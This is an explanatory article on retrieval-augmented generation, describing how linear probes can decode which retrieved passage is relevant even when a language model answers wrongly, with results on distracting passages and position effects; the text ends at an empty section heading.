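# When language models internally recognise the relevant passage but answer wrongly

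## What does it mean to say that a model recognised a passage but did not use it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection such as Wikipedia and places them in a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from the whole prompt. Engineers use RAG because a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, is incomplete and goes out of date, and replacing a passage is far cheaper than retraining. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) describes the answer as a draw from a distribution $p_\theta(Y \mid I, q, S_q)$, where $q$ is the question, $S_q$ the set of retrieved passages and $I$ the instructions. The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so the search can affect the answer only through the text in the prompt.

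Search systems sometimes return passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. Models sometimes take a wrong answer from such a passage even though the right answer is also in the prompt. Researchers have found that in some of these cases, a simple classifier can still pick out the useful passage from the model's internal numbers. The recognition–use gap is the difference between what such a classifier can decode about a passage's relevance and what the model's answer reflects. "Recognised" here means only that the information could be decoded, and implies nothing about awareness.

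### From prompt to first word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out how the transformer, the usual design, turns them into a prediction. The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

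$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The feed-forward part of each layer processes each token's hidden state separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel, and each head gives the current token and every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The head then adds a weighted sum of the information from those positions to the current hidden state, so a passage with a large weight contributes a lot to that state.

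At the last token of the prompt the heads can reach every passage, the question and the instructions. The model takes the final-layer hidden state at that position, turns it into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here $h_L$ is the final hidden state, LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is a matrix learned in training. The model uses these probabilities to select the first word of the answer, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next word.

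Many experiments read the hidden state at the last prompt token because that is the last position before the answer begins. This can miss part of how the model uses the passages, since later words of the answer come from later positions, whose attention heads can read the passages again. Yeh and Li list this as a limitation of their own work.

### Relevant, distracting and random passages

Suppose someone asks who designed the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge near Edinburgh, and the search system returns two passages. The first states that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. This is a relevant passage, meaning one that contains the answer or directly supports it. The second states that Thomas Bouch designed the first Tay Bridge. It also names a Scottish railway bridge and an engineer and uses the word "designed", but it does not support the right answer, so it is a distracting passage,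 or near miss. A passage about growing coffee would be a random passage, because it has no connection to the question. If the model answers "Thomas Bouch", the distracting passage probably caused the error.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, correctly named the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* when it had no passage to read. It got the question wrong when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a different character. Random passages also sharply reduced the model's accuracy on all five question sets tested.

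Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, put a number on how distracting a passage is. They give a model the question and one irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or else to output NO-RESPONSE. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model does not abstain:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

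In practice, the score is computed from the probability of the first token of NO-RESPONSE, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. A score near 1 means that the model will almost certainly extract an answer from a passage that doesn't contain one. Passages that score above 0.8 are called "hard", and those below 0.2 are called "weak".

The measure would be of little interest if it described only prompts with nothing useful in them. So they put the relevant passage back, added one irrelevant passage beside it, and averaged over both orders. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the relevant passage alone, and the percentage points that each model lost when a distracting passage joined it:

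| Model | Correct with relevant passage only | Points lost to a weak distracting passage | Points lost to a hard distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

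The three smallest models lose more than 11 points when given one hard distracting passage, and a 70-billion-parameter model still loses about 6. When asked when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, Llama-3.2-3B had the relevant passage, with the answer April 2005, but replied with 29 September 2007, a date from a neighbouring passage about a later dub of the same series. All seven models gave that neighbouring passage the maximum score of 1. Scores from different models generally correlate strongly, so much of the effect seems to depend on the passage.

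Better search doesn't solve the problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages near the top. Presumably the irrelevant passages that remain after two rounds of selection are the ones that look most like an answer.

These are mostly small models from 2024, but the harm persists in later ones. Yeh and Li added three distracting passages to a relevant one, and three models from 2025 lost 8 to 14 points on trivia questions that they could not answer unaided. In very long prompts a few near misses can do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held the length of the prompt fixed and varied the share of distracting passages in the filler. For Qwen2.5-7B, at 128,000 tokens and with the rest of the filler made of trivial sentences, 58 per cent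 of the total loss in accuracy came with the first tenth. Their explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1. If $p$ is now the share of distracting passages, the weight left for the relevant passage is about

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)a + pb + c}$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure the pull of the harmless and the distracting filler, and $c$ that of the instructions and question. Distracting text pulls much harder, so $b$ is much larger than $a$ and the curve drops steeply at the start and then flattens.

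The distracting effect depends on how well a model follows instructions. Falcon-3-3B often answers regardless of what the instruction says, which raises its scores whatever the passage. A more important limitation is that the distracting effect measures only output. A high score shows that the model failed to reject the passage in its response, but not whether its hidden states marked the passage as unhelpful.

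### Reading relevance from a hidden state

The usual instrument for that second question is a linear probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general scheme: run a model, record its internal vectors, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them. For relevance, a researcher collects pairs of questions and passages with human labels, 1 for relevant and 0 for not. The model processes each pair, and the researcher saves the hidden state $h$ at the last prompt token for a chosen layer. Training then means finding a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ such that

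$$P(\text{relevant} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out high for the pairs with label 1 and low for the others. Nothing in the language model changes. The probe amounts to one direction in the space of hidden states, along which relevant cases tend to lie further out. That simplicity is deliberate. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, gives the reason for choosing a linear probe: success then shows that a single straight boundary separates the cases, which is a stronger claim than that the information is in there somehow.

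With many passages in one prompt, the label can be a position. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, put 30 documents in the prompt and trained probes to name the place of the one with the answer. Such a probe has a separate $w_k$ and $b_k$ for each position $k$:

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Random guessing is right one time in 30 in one design and one time in two in the other, which uses a balanced yes-or-no label, so their raw accuracies are not comparable.

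The probe has to be tested on questions that were not in its training data, because training on the same questions could raise its score. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) train a separate probe for every layer and split their data by question, so that all passages for one question fall on the same side of the split.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) shows why the held-out test matters. Di Cicco gave a small Qwen model 444 coding tasks, saved its hidden state at the last prompt token, before it wrote any code, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the code would pass its tests. Each hidden state has 2,560 numbers, and the probe was trained on 80 per cent of the tasks, only about 355 examples, so an unregularised linear classifier could fit even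 random labels perfectly. On held-out tasks, over 50 random splits, the probe scored 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, well above guessing, so the probe could have been relying partly on length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still scored 0.842.

Those scores are AUROCs. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

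$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 73 held-out pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of pairs, an AUROC of 0.74. With so few pairs, the uncertainty interval runs from 0.64 to 0.83. A crude classifier that used only the words did just as well.

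The AUROC depends on which pairs of passages are compared. In the illustration, a probe could rank the Fowler and Baker passage above the coffee passage every time and still often fail to rank it above the Bouch passage. Even a high AUROC on hard pairs shows only that relevance is decodable, which, as Belinkov stresses, does not show that the model uses it.

### Four cases

Suppose every prompt in a set of questions contains a relevant passage. For each question, the probe either picks out that passage or does not, and the model's answer is either right or wrong.

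| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | The probe picks the Fowler and Baker passage; the model answers "Fowler and Baker". | The probe picks the Fowler and Baker passage; the model answers "Thomas Bouch". |
| **Probe wrong** | The probe picks the Tay Bridge passage; the model answers "Fowler and Baker", perhaps from parametric knowledge. | The probe picks the Tay Bridge passage; the model answers "Thomas Bouch". |

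The recognition–use gap is most interesting when the probe identifies the relevant passage but the model answers wrongly. When both the probe and the answer are wrong, there is no sign that the relevance information was available, and the model may have failed to read the passages properly in the first place.

It is tempting to measure the gap by subtracting the model's average accuracy from the probe's. That gives the wrong quantity. Let $G$ be the share of questions with a right probe and a wrong answer, and $D$ the share with a wrong probe and a right answer. Questions where both are right count equally towards both averages, so they cancel:

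$$\text{probe accuracy} - \text{answer accuracy} = G - D$$

Suppose the probe is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the model on 60. Then $G$, the number of questions the probe gets right and the model gets wrong, could be anywhere from 20 to 40. If both are right on 70, their averages are equal, but $G$ could be as high as 30. An AUROC is even less informative, because it summarises rankings over many pairs and doesn't show whether the probe is right on any particular question.

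*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence for this worry. It compared probes with models' answers question by question, for two older models judging factual claims rather than passages. On two of the three datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. On science questions, GPT-J scored 84.1 per cent, its probe scored 88.6, and a weighted average of their probabilities scored 90.5. With two possible answers, the average could beat the probe only if the model was right on some questions that the probe got wrong.

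Lu and colleagues report average accuracies for the probe and the answer. Where the probe's average is higher on the same questions, the difference is a lower bound on $G$, which may be much larger. They also point out that locating a document and citing it correctly are different abilities, so some of those wrong answers may come from a model that used the right passage but misread it.

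## Can a probe locate the relevant passage when the answer is wrong?

The best-known evidence that a probe can locate the relevant passage when the model answers wrongly comes from Lu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who named this pattern "know but don't tell" in 2024. The models they tested are old and the effect they set out to explain has shrunk, so the study is now of historical interest.

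### Information in the middle of the prompt

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported that effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked highest among those without the answer. Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could drop by more than 20 percentage points depending on the passage's position. At worst, the model scored below the 56.1 per cent it achieved with no passages at all, compared with 88.3 per cent when given only the relevant passage.

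Liu and colleagues also tested the models on a task that required no comprehension. The prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random strings, each a key and a value, and the model had to return the value for one key. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models again did worse when the relevant pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the key before the list as well as after it brought near-perfect scores. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so without the early key the model processes every pair before it reaches the key it has to match. With documents, however, putting the question both before and after them hardly changed how accuracy varied with the position of the relevant document.

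Lu and colleagues trained probes to test whether models failed to locate the passage in the middle of the context or located it but failed to use it.

### What the probes found

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on prompts containing either 100 key–value pairs or 30 documents. The relevant item appeared at 11 positions, from the start of the list to the end in steps of a tenth. Each task had 10,000 sets of items, and so 110,000 prompts. For every layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to predict which of the 11 positions held the relevant item. Random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The test prompts contained different pairs and documents from the training prompts.

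On key–value pairs, the probes located the right pair almost perfectly by layer 13, regardless of its position, while the models' own answers were often much less accurate. The strings are random, so only the right pair's match with the requested key distinguishes it, and the probes can't have relied on style. Probes for documents were less accurate, but the best layer's probe was still more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Locating documents in the middle took more layers than locating those at the start, and the probes' accuracy on middle documents declined after its peak.

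How often was the probe right when the answer was wrong? The averages that Lu and colleagues report set a minimum for $G$, the share of prompts with a right probe and a wrong answer. Dividing that minimum by the share of wrong answers gives, for probe accuracy $P$ and answer accuracy $A$,

$$\text{share of wrong answers with a right probe} \;\geq\; \frac{P - A}{1 - A}$$

Suppose the probe is right on 99 of 100 prompts and the model on 70. The probe is then right on at least 29 of the 30 prompts that the model gets wrong. For key–value pairs, a near-perfect probe is therefore enough to show that the relevant pair can be located when the answer is wrong. The averages for documents are less conclusive. If the probe is right on 80 prompts and the model on 60, the probe could be right on as few as half of the prompts that the model gets wrong.

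In a further experiment with 35 to 50 documents, Lu and colleagues compared the layer at which the probe peaked with the accuracy of the model's answers. Positions with a later peak had lower answer accuracy ($p < 0.00005$). They read this as a sign that early localisation helps the model to answer. However, the experiment compared positions rather than individual questions. Middle positions have both late peaks and poor answers, so anything else that makes the middle hard would produce the same trend. They also left out positions where the probe scored 60 per cent or less.

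Their plots suggest another reason for caution about the layers. For one set of documents, they moved the relevant document through the 11 positions and plotted Llama's hidden states in two dimensions. The points are mixed together in the early layers, line up in order of position in the middle layers, and lose that order near the output. A point at the end of the line has a neighbour on only one side, so a classifier will confuse it less often than a point in the middle. Middle positions could then need more layers to reach the same probe score even if the model located the document equally early at every position.

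### Is the comparison fair?

The probe's task is easier than the model's because it only has to pick one of 11 positions, whereas the model has to write out the answer. In the key–value task, the model has to copy a random string of 36 characters, and one wrong character makes the answer wrong even if the model located the right pair. Some of the gap on that task may come from copying errors.

The probe was also trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the model had only an instruction. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) discusses this problem for a different task, spotting which words a speaker stresses. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.8 27B scored 66.7 per cent with three categories, and prompting the same model did not recover that information. The paper warns that the two methods use labels differently. Training on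 labels adjusts the probe, which is a measuring instrument, whereas the model itself has to work with the examples in a prompt. A gap between their results therefore doesn't show that the model could have done better with what it was given.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours the probe, but with this many prompts, luck can add little. A larger concern is that the answer comes from the final layer. If the position of a middle document is easiest to decode halfway through the model and harder to decode later, the best probe describes information that may no longer be present in that form when the model starts to write.

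Even a perfect location probe leaves open whether the model had extracted what the document says. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, come closer to the content. Their prompts assign words to keys, for example "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, add filler text, and ask for the word assigned to KEY1. In a harder version the prompt assigns several words to one key in turn and asks for the first. They then trained a probe to predict the correct word itself, using only cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-3B, with the probe at the final layer:

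| Task | Filler tokens | Model correct | Probe correct when the model chose a wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| One key, several words | 256 | 6.9 | 35.4 |
| One key, several words | 512 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

Karim and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of about 2 per cent, since there are some 50 candidate words. That baseline is low, because a probe that detected only which words the prompt assigns could guess among them. Their example of the two-key prompt assigns two words, so such a guess would be right half the time. Their example of the harder prompt assigns three, which would give 33 per cent. Only the 73.9 per cent score is clearly above these levels. So when the model answered wrongly, the probe could often decode the correct word at the shorter distance, but much less often at the longer one. The tasks are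 artificial and the model is small, and Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for questions about documents.

A gap of this kind can also appear without a probe. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text into multiple-choice problems. Llama-3.1-8B recited the problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but when asked to solve it, the model was 24.2 per cent less accurate than on the short version. This comparison avoids the trained classifier, but the model recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so it may not have retrieved the same text when it gave a wrong answer. The result also suggests that a model can find and copy the right text but reason from it badly, a failure that Lu and colleagues could not have distinguished from the one they reported.

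*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar gap between internal representations and responses in models that read images of documents. Probes on the last token again scored best in many tasks, mostly in the upper layers.

### Does position still matter?

Strong models make few errors on simple lookup, so there are few wrong answers to probe. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, planted 26 facts in text that nearly filled the prompt limit of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model retrieved all of them regardless of position.

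*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test on recent models. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still had a slight U-shaped curve, but with 500 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of two or three points. Arabic was harder for some models, with a difference of 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4. The curves flattened when models wrote out their reasoning first. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions where this helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 28 per cent of them, the version without reasoning had cited documents but missed the most relevant one, and in 38 per cent it had failed to reconcile conflicting documents.

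Their test was easier than the original in one respect, because they drew the other 19 documents at random. Filler that resembles the target can still greatly lower accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem among other, unanswered maths problems, in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all 50 target problems when they were at the end of the prompt but only 68 per cent when they were in the middle. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 98 to 78 per cent, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro from 100 to 44. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 lost at most 4 points, even at 64,000 tokens. Unanswered problems may lower accuracy partly because models confuse which one to solve. In five earlier models, 76 per cent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when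 the target was in the middle, against 22 per cent when it was at the end.

Accuracy does not always follow a U shape as the relevant passage changes position. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved text, and they did far better when the relevant passage came first than when it came anywhere else. As that passage moved from first to last place, the share of errors in which the model took its answer from a distracting passage rose from 20.8 to 41.8 per cent. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, most models were best at restoring a missing sentence in the middle, but did worst there on tasks about words and paragraphs.

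Older text models still show the original pattern when the other documents are near misses, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, found with Vicuna-7B. With five passages, one relevant and the rest only weakly distracting, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, got a much shallower curve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the position of the relevant passage:

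| Test | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20 documents (Ma and colleagues) | 62.8 | 52.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 5 passages (Cuconasu and colleagues) | 80.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image questions, 10 passages (*Lost at the End*) | 45.2 | 32.3 | 28.6 |

Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to training data. If the training prompts list passages in search order, the strongest near misses come first, and a model can learn to discount early passages. They trained a small add-on to Vicuna on 2,287 prompts that placed the relevant passage at random among shuffled near misses. The target was the model's own answer when it saw the relevant passage alone, so the training supplied no new facts. Accuracy with the relevant passage in fifteenth place rose from 51.3 to 68.1 per cent, though in first place it fell from 62.8 to 58.4. The training took under an hour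 on one processor, so it probably changed which passages the model based its answers on rather than teaching it to understand passages it couldn't understand before. That fits the idea that the earlier errors with passages in the middle arose partly because the model didn't use passages it could understand.

In ordinary RAG, position matters less than any of these controlled tests suggest. Cuconasu and colleagues put the top five passages from a search system into the prompt in different orders. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 68.5 per cent with the passages in search order, 71.0 in random order and 71.7 with the top-ranked passages in the positions it favoured. None of the deliberate orderings differed significantly from the random one, for this model or for three Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. They attribute this to search ranking both relevant passages and strong near misses near the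 top, so an ordering that puts relevant passages in favoured positions tends to put near misses there too. When they moved a single hard distracting passage among weak ones, its distracting effect was 36 to 44 per cent at the start or end of the list and 28 to 34 per cent in between.

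## How well do hidden states separate relevant passages from near misses?

A probe that can tell the Forth Bridge passage from the coffee passage may detect only a change of subject, which would not help it tell the Forth Bridge passage from the Tay Bridge passage. Yeh and Li gave the same models relevant, distracting and random passages, so their results show how much the separation depends on whether the wrong passage is distracting or random.

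They sampled 200 questions from each of four collections: TriviaQA (quiz questions), Natural Questions, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning). The models were Google's Gemma3-27B, Meta's Llama4-17B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Each model first answered every question without a passage. The questions it got right count as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. On StrategyQA a guess is right about half the time, so the models probably got some of the easy questions there right by guessing.

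For each question, a search system returned 20 passages from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, and GPT-5 labelled them as relevant, distracting or neither. The random passages came from searches for other questions in the same set. The "distracting" label is broad. For a question about who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, the distracting passage is a podcast blurb that mentions the festival and the year but no guitarist. A passage that named the wrong guitarist would be far more likely to mislead a model, so averages over this group probably understate the harm from the worst near misses.

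### Separation by layer

Yeh and Li recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token, with no passage and with a single relevant, distracting or random passage. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the states along the two directions in which they vary most. In Llama4-17B on TriviaQA, the states for all three kinds of passage overlap at layer 12. By layer 23, the states for random passages form their own cluster. The states for relevant and distracting passages are still mixed together at layer 35. They partly separate after that, but still overlap at the final layer.

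The plots also show how far each state lies from the model's state with no passage. In the early layers, a relevant passage moves the state a long way. The states with and without the passage begin to converge after layer 35 and are close together by layer 46. Yeh and Li take this as a sign that late layers rely more on parametric knowledge than on the retrieved text. But the last layers prepare the next word, so the states may converge because a model about to give an answer is in much the same state whether the answer comes from memory or from a passage.

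A bigger problem is that a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the plot shows two. PCA picks those two because the states vary a lot along them, but that variation may have nothing to do with relevance. Groups that overlap in the plot could still be perfectly separable along another direction. In Yeh and Li's final-layer plots, for example, the states with a relevant passage lie near the states with no passage, yet their linear probe separated the two with high accuracy. The states were, on average, about half as far from the probe's boundary as when the passage was random.

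They used PCA to reduce each state to 16 numbers, then ran five comparisons of this sort. One supports the claim that random passages do not stand out immediately. In an early layer, a probe for telling relevant from random passages was right between 49 and 77 per cent of the time. None of the five compares relevant with distracting passages, so the claim that models struggle to tell those two apart internally rests on the plots.

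### Abstention when the passage is random

With random passages, the internal separation corresponds to an obvious difference in behaviour. The table gives percentages for Gemma3-27B on the easy TriviaQA questions before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Version | Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
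| Base | Distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

The instruction-tuned model can answer these questions unaided, but with a random passage in the prompt it declines almost all of them. It also abstains on 98.1 per cent of the hard questions, where abstaining is much more sensible. This is close to the opposite of the recognition–use gap. The model's state reflects that the passage is useless, and this affects the output so strongly that the model also stops using what it learned in training.

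Yeh and Li regard this abstention as a defect, because they think an ideal model would point out that the passage doesn't help and then answer anyway. But a company that wants a chatbot to answer only from its own documents would presumably prefer it to abstain. The strength of the effect varies by model and question set. Given random passages and easy questions, instruction-tuned Llama4-17B abstained 58.8 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 98.8 per cent on PopQA.

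Yeh and Li also found that the further a passage moves the final state from the no-passage state, the more likely the model is to abstain. In the base models, which rarely abstain on easy questions, that movement largely disappears. The final-layer cluster is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. The final state determines the next word, so if nearly every random passage leads to a refusal, the final states for those passages have to differ from the others. The separation at layer 23 is more informative because it appears long before the output, although the states there may already reflect a coming refusal.

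Random text affects base models too. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five of them and found that unrelated sentences lower the score of the right answer, even though the attention heads that respond to answer-like words mostly do not attend to those sentences.

Near misses produce a less consistent response. The instruction-tuned Gemma abstains on 61.8 per cent of the easy questions when the passage is distracting, so it often detects something about the passage. But it answers another 29.7 per cent wrongly, even though it had answered all of these correctly with no passage.

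### Classifiers trained on near misses

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, made the kind of comparison missing from Yeh and Li's probes. They gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B questions, each with a passage that either contained the answer or did not. In two of their four question sets, the passages without the answer were similar to the relevant passages they replaced. For example, one question asks when the NBA, the American basketball league, added the three-point line, but its passage describes a soccer league that also had one.

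They took the average hidden state over the unanswerable examples and subtracted the average over the answerable ones:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{unanswerable}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answerable})$$

A new example gets the score $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, which measures how far its state lies along this direction, and is classified as yes or no by comparing the score with a threshold. To choose among layers and token positions, the researchers added each candidate $v$ to the hidden state and kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to write "unanswerable". The chosen layers were always near the middle of the model.

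They report F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over the four sets, the direction scored 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma. A logistic regression, trained like the probes described earlier, scored slightly higher, at 86.5 and 87.8. But on question sets absent from its training data, its recall of unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent for the direction. Some of the remaining errors are labelling mistakes, which accounted for 26 per cent of the failures that Lavi and colleagues examined.

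Near misses can therefore be separated from relevant passages well above chance in the middle layers, where Yeh and Li's plots show the two mixed together. The models differ, so the results need not conflict, but the limits of a two-dimensional plot probably explain much of the difference.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, used the same sort of direction with Qwen2.5-7B. Half of their examples were answerable, so guessing would score 50. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions when the direction came from the same question set and, averaged, when it came from each of the other three:

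| Question set | Direction from the same set | Directions from the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 95.2 | 90.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| MuSiQue, curated version | 79.3 | 76.2 |
| MuSiQue, full version | 70.0 | 69.3 |

The small losses in the last column suggest that the direction captures something general about whether a passage contains the answer, rather than features specific to one dataset. RepLiQA's documents do not appear on the web, so the model can't know the answers from training. The signal there must come from reading the passage, which is evidence against the idea that a model can recognise a relevant passage only by checking it against parametric knowledge.

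MuSiQue is harder because its questions combine several facts, so a passage can support one step but not the next. For example, a question might ask for the county where a named chess player was born, when one text gives his birthplace and another gives the county that town is near. The classifier is right on 70 per cent of its decisions on this dataset.

Luo and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on examples whose content they had replaced with unrelated text. The direction separated these from intact examples with an AUROC of 0.962. On SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions look plausible for the passage, the same model's AUROC was 0.836. A lower score is expected when the questions look plausible, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways.

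All these results come from prompts that called for some judgement of the passage. Lavi and colleagues encouraged the model to abstain if the passage did not contain the answer. Luo and colleagues asked it outright whether the passage contained enough information. Bernardelle and colleagues, who also found that relevance was linearly decodable, used models as relevance judges. If a prompt only asks for an answer, the model may do less to work out whether the passage contains it, and a probe could then find a weaker signal.

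### Passages with a false answer

Search results can also contain a passage that answers the question incorrectly. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) created such passages by having GPT-4o replace every mention of the correct answer in a TriviaQA passage with a plausible wrong one. For comparison, they used unrelated passages from other questions. The model saw one passage at a time.

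Instead of training a probe on relevance, they combined two existing measures into a score for passage $C$ and question $Q$:

$$\Psi(Q, C) = \text{ECS}(Q, C) - \lambda \cdot \text{PKS}(Q, C)$$

The external context score (ECS) is high when the hidden states of the answer's tokens resemble those of the passage tokens they attend to most. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predictions, a proxy for what the model contributes from memory. The constant $\lambda$ puts the two scores on the same scale. A high $\Psi$ suggests that the answer relies on the passage rather than on memory.

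Across four models, $\Psi$ was higher for the original passage than for the altered one on 79.2 per cent of questions, and higher than for the unrelated one on 84.3 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent. When Liu and colleagues instead asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the rating was higher for the original passage than for the altered one on only 21.4 per cent of questions, and higher than for the unrelated one on 78.6 per cent.

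Ties probably account for many of the failures behind the 21.4 per cent figure. The ratings are whole numbers, and Liu and colleagues counted a success only when the original passage's rating was strictly higher than the false passage's, so a model that always claimed 95 per cent confidence would score zero. The result therefore shows that stated confidence is uninformative here, not that it favours the false passage.

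The altered passages are also a poor substitute for near misses. Only the answer has changed, so the subject and wording give no sign of the error, and the main clue is a conflict with what the model already knows. By contrast, a passage saying that Thomas Bouch designed the Tay Bridge is true, and a model could reject it as an answer to the Forth Bridge question just by reading carefully. $\Psi$ also depends on the tokens of the answer, so it describes a choice the model has already made.

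Liu and colleagues point out that $\Psi$ ranked the original passage above an unrelated one 86.3 per cent of the time, yet Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 70.8 per cent with no passage to 57.9 per cent with the unrelated one. They conclude that recognising an unhelpful passage is not enough to steer the model to the right answer. However, an unrelated passage can't help with questions that the model doesn't know, so only the 12.9-point drop in accuracy needs explaining. The averages don't show whether $\Psi$ ranked the passages correctly on the questions that the model answered correctly with no passage but wrongly with the unrelated one.

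### Near misses beside a relevant passage

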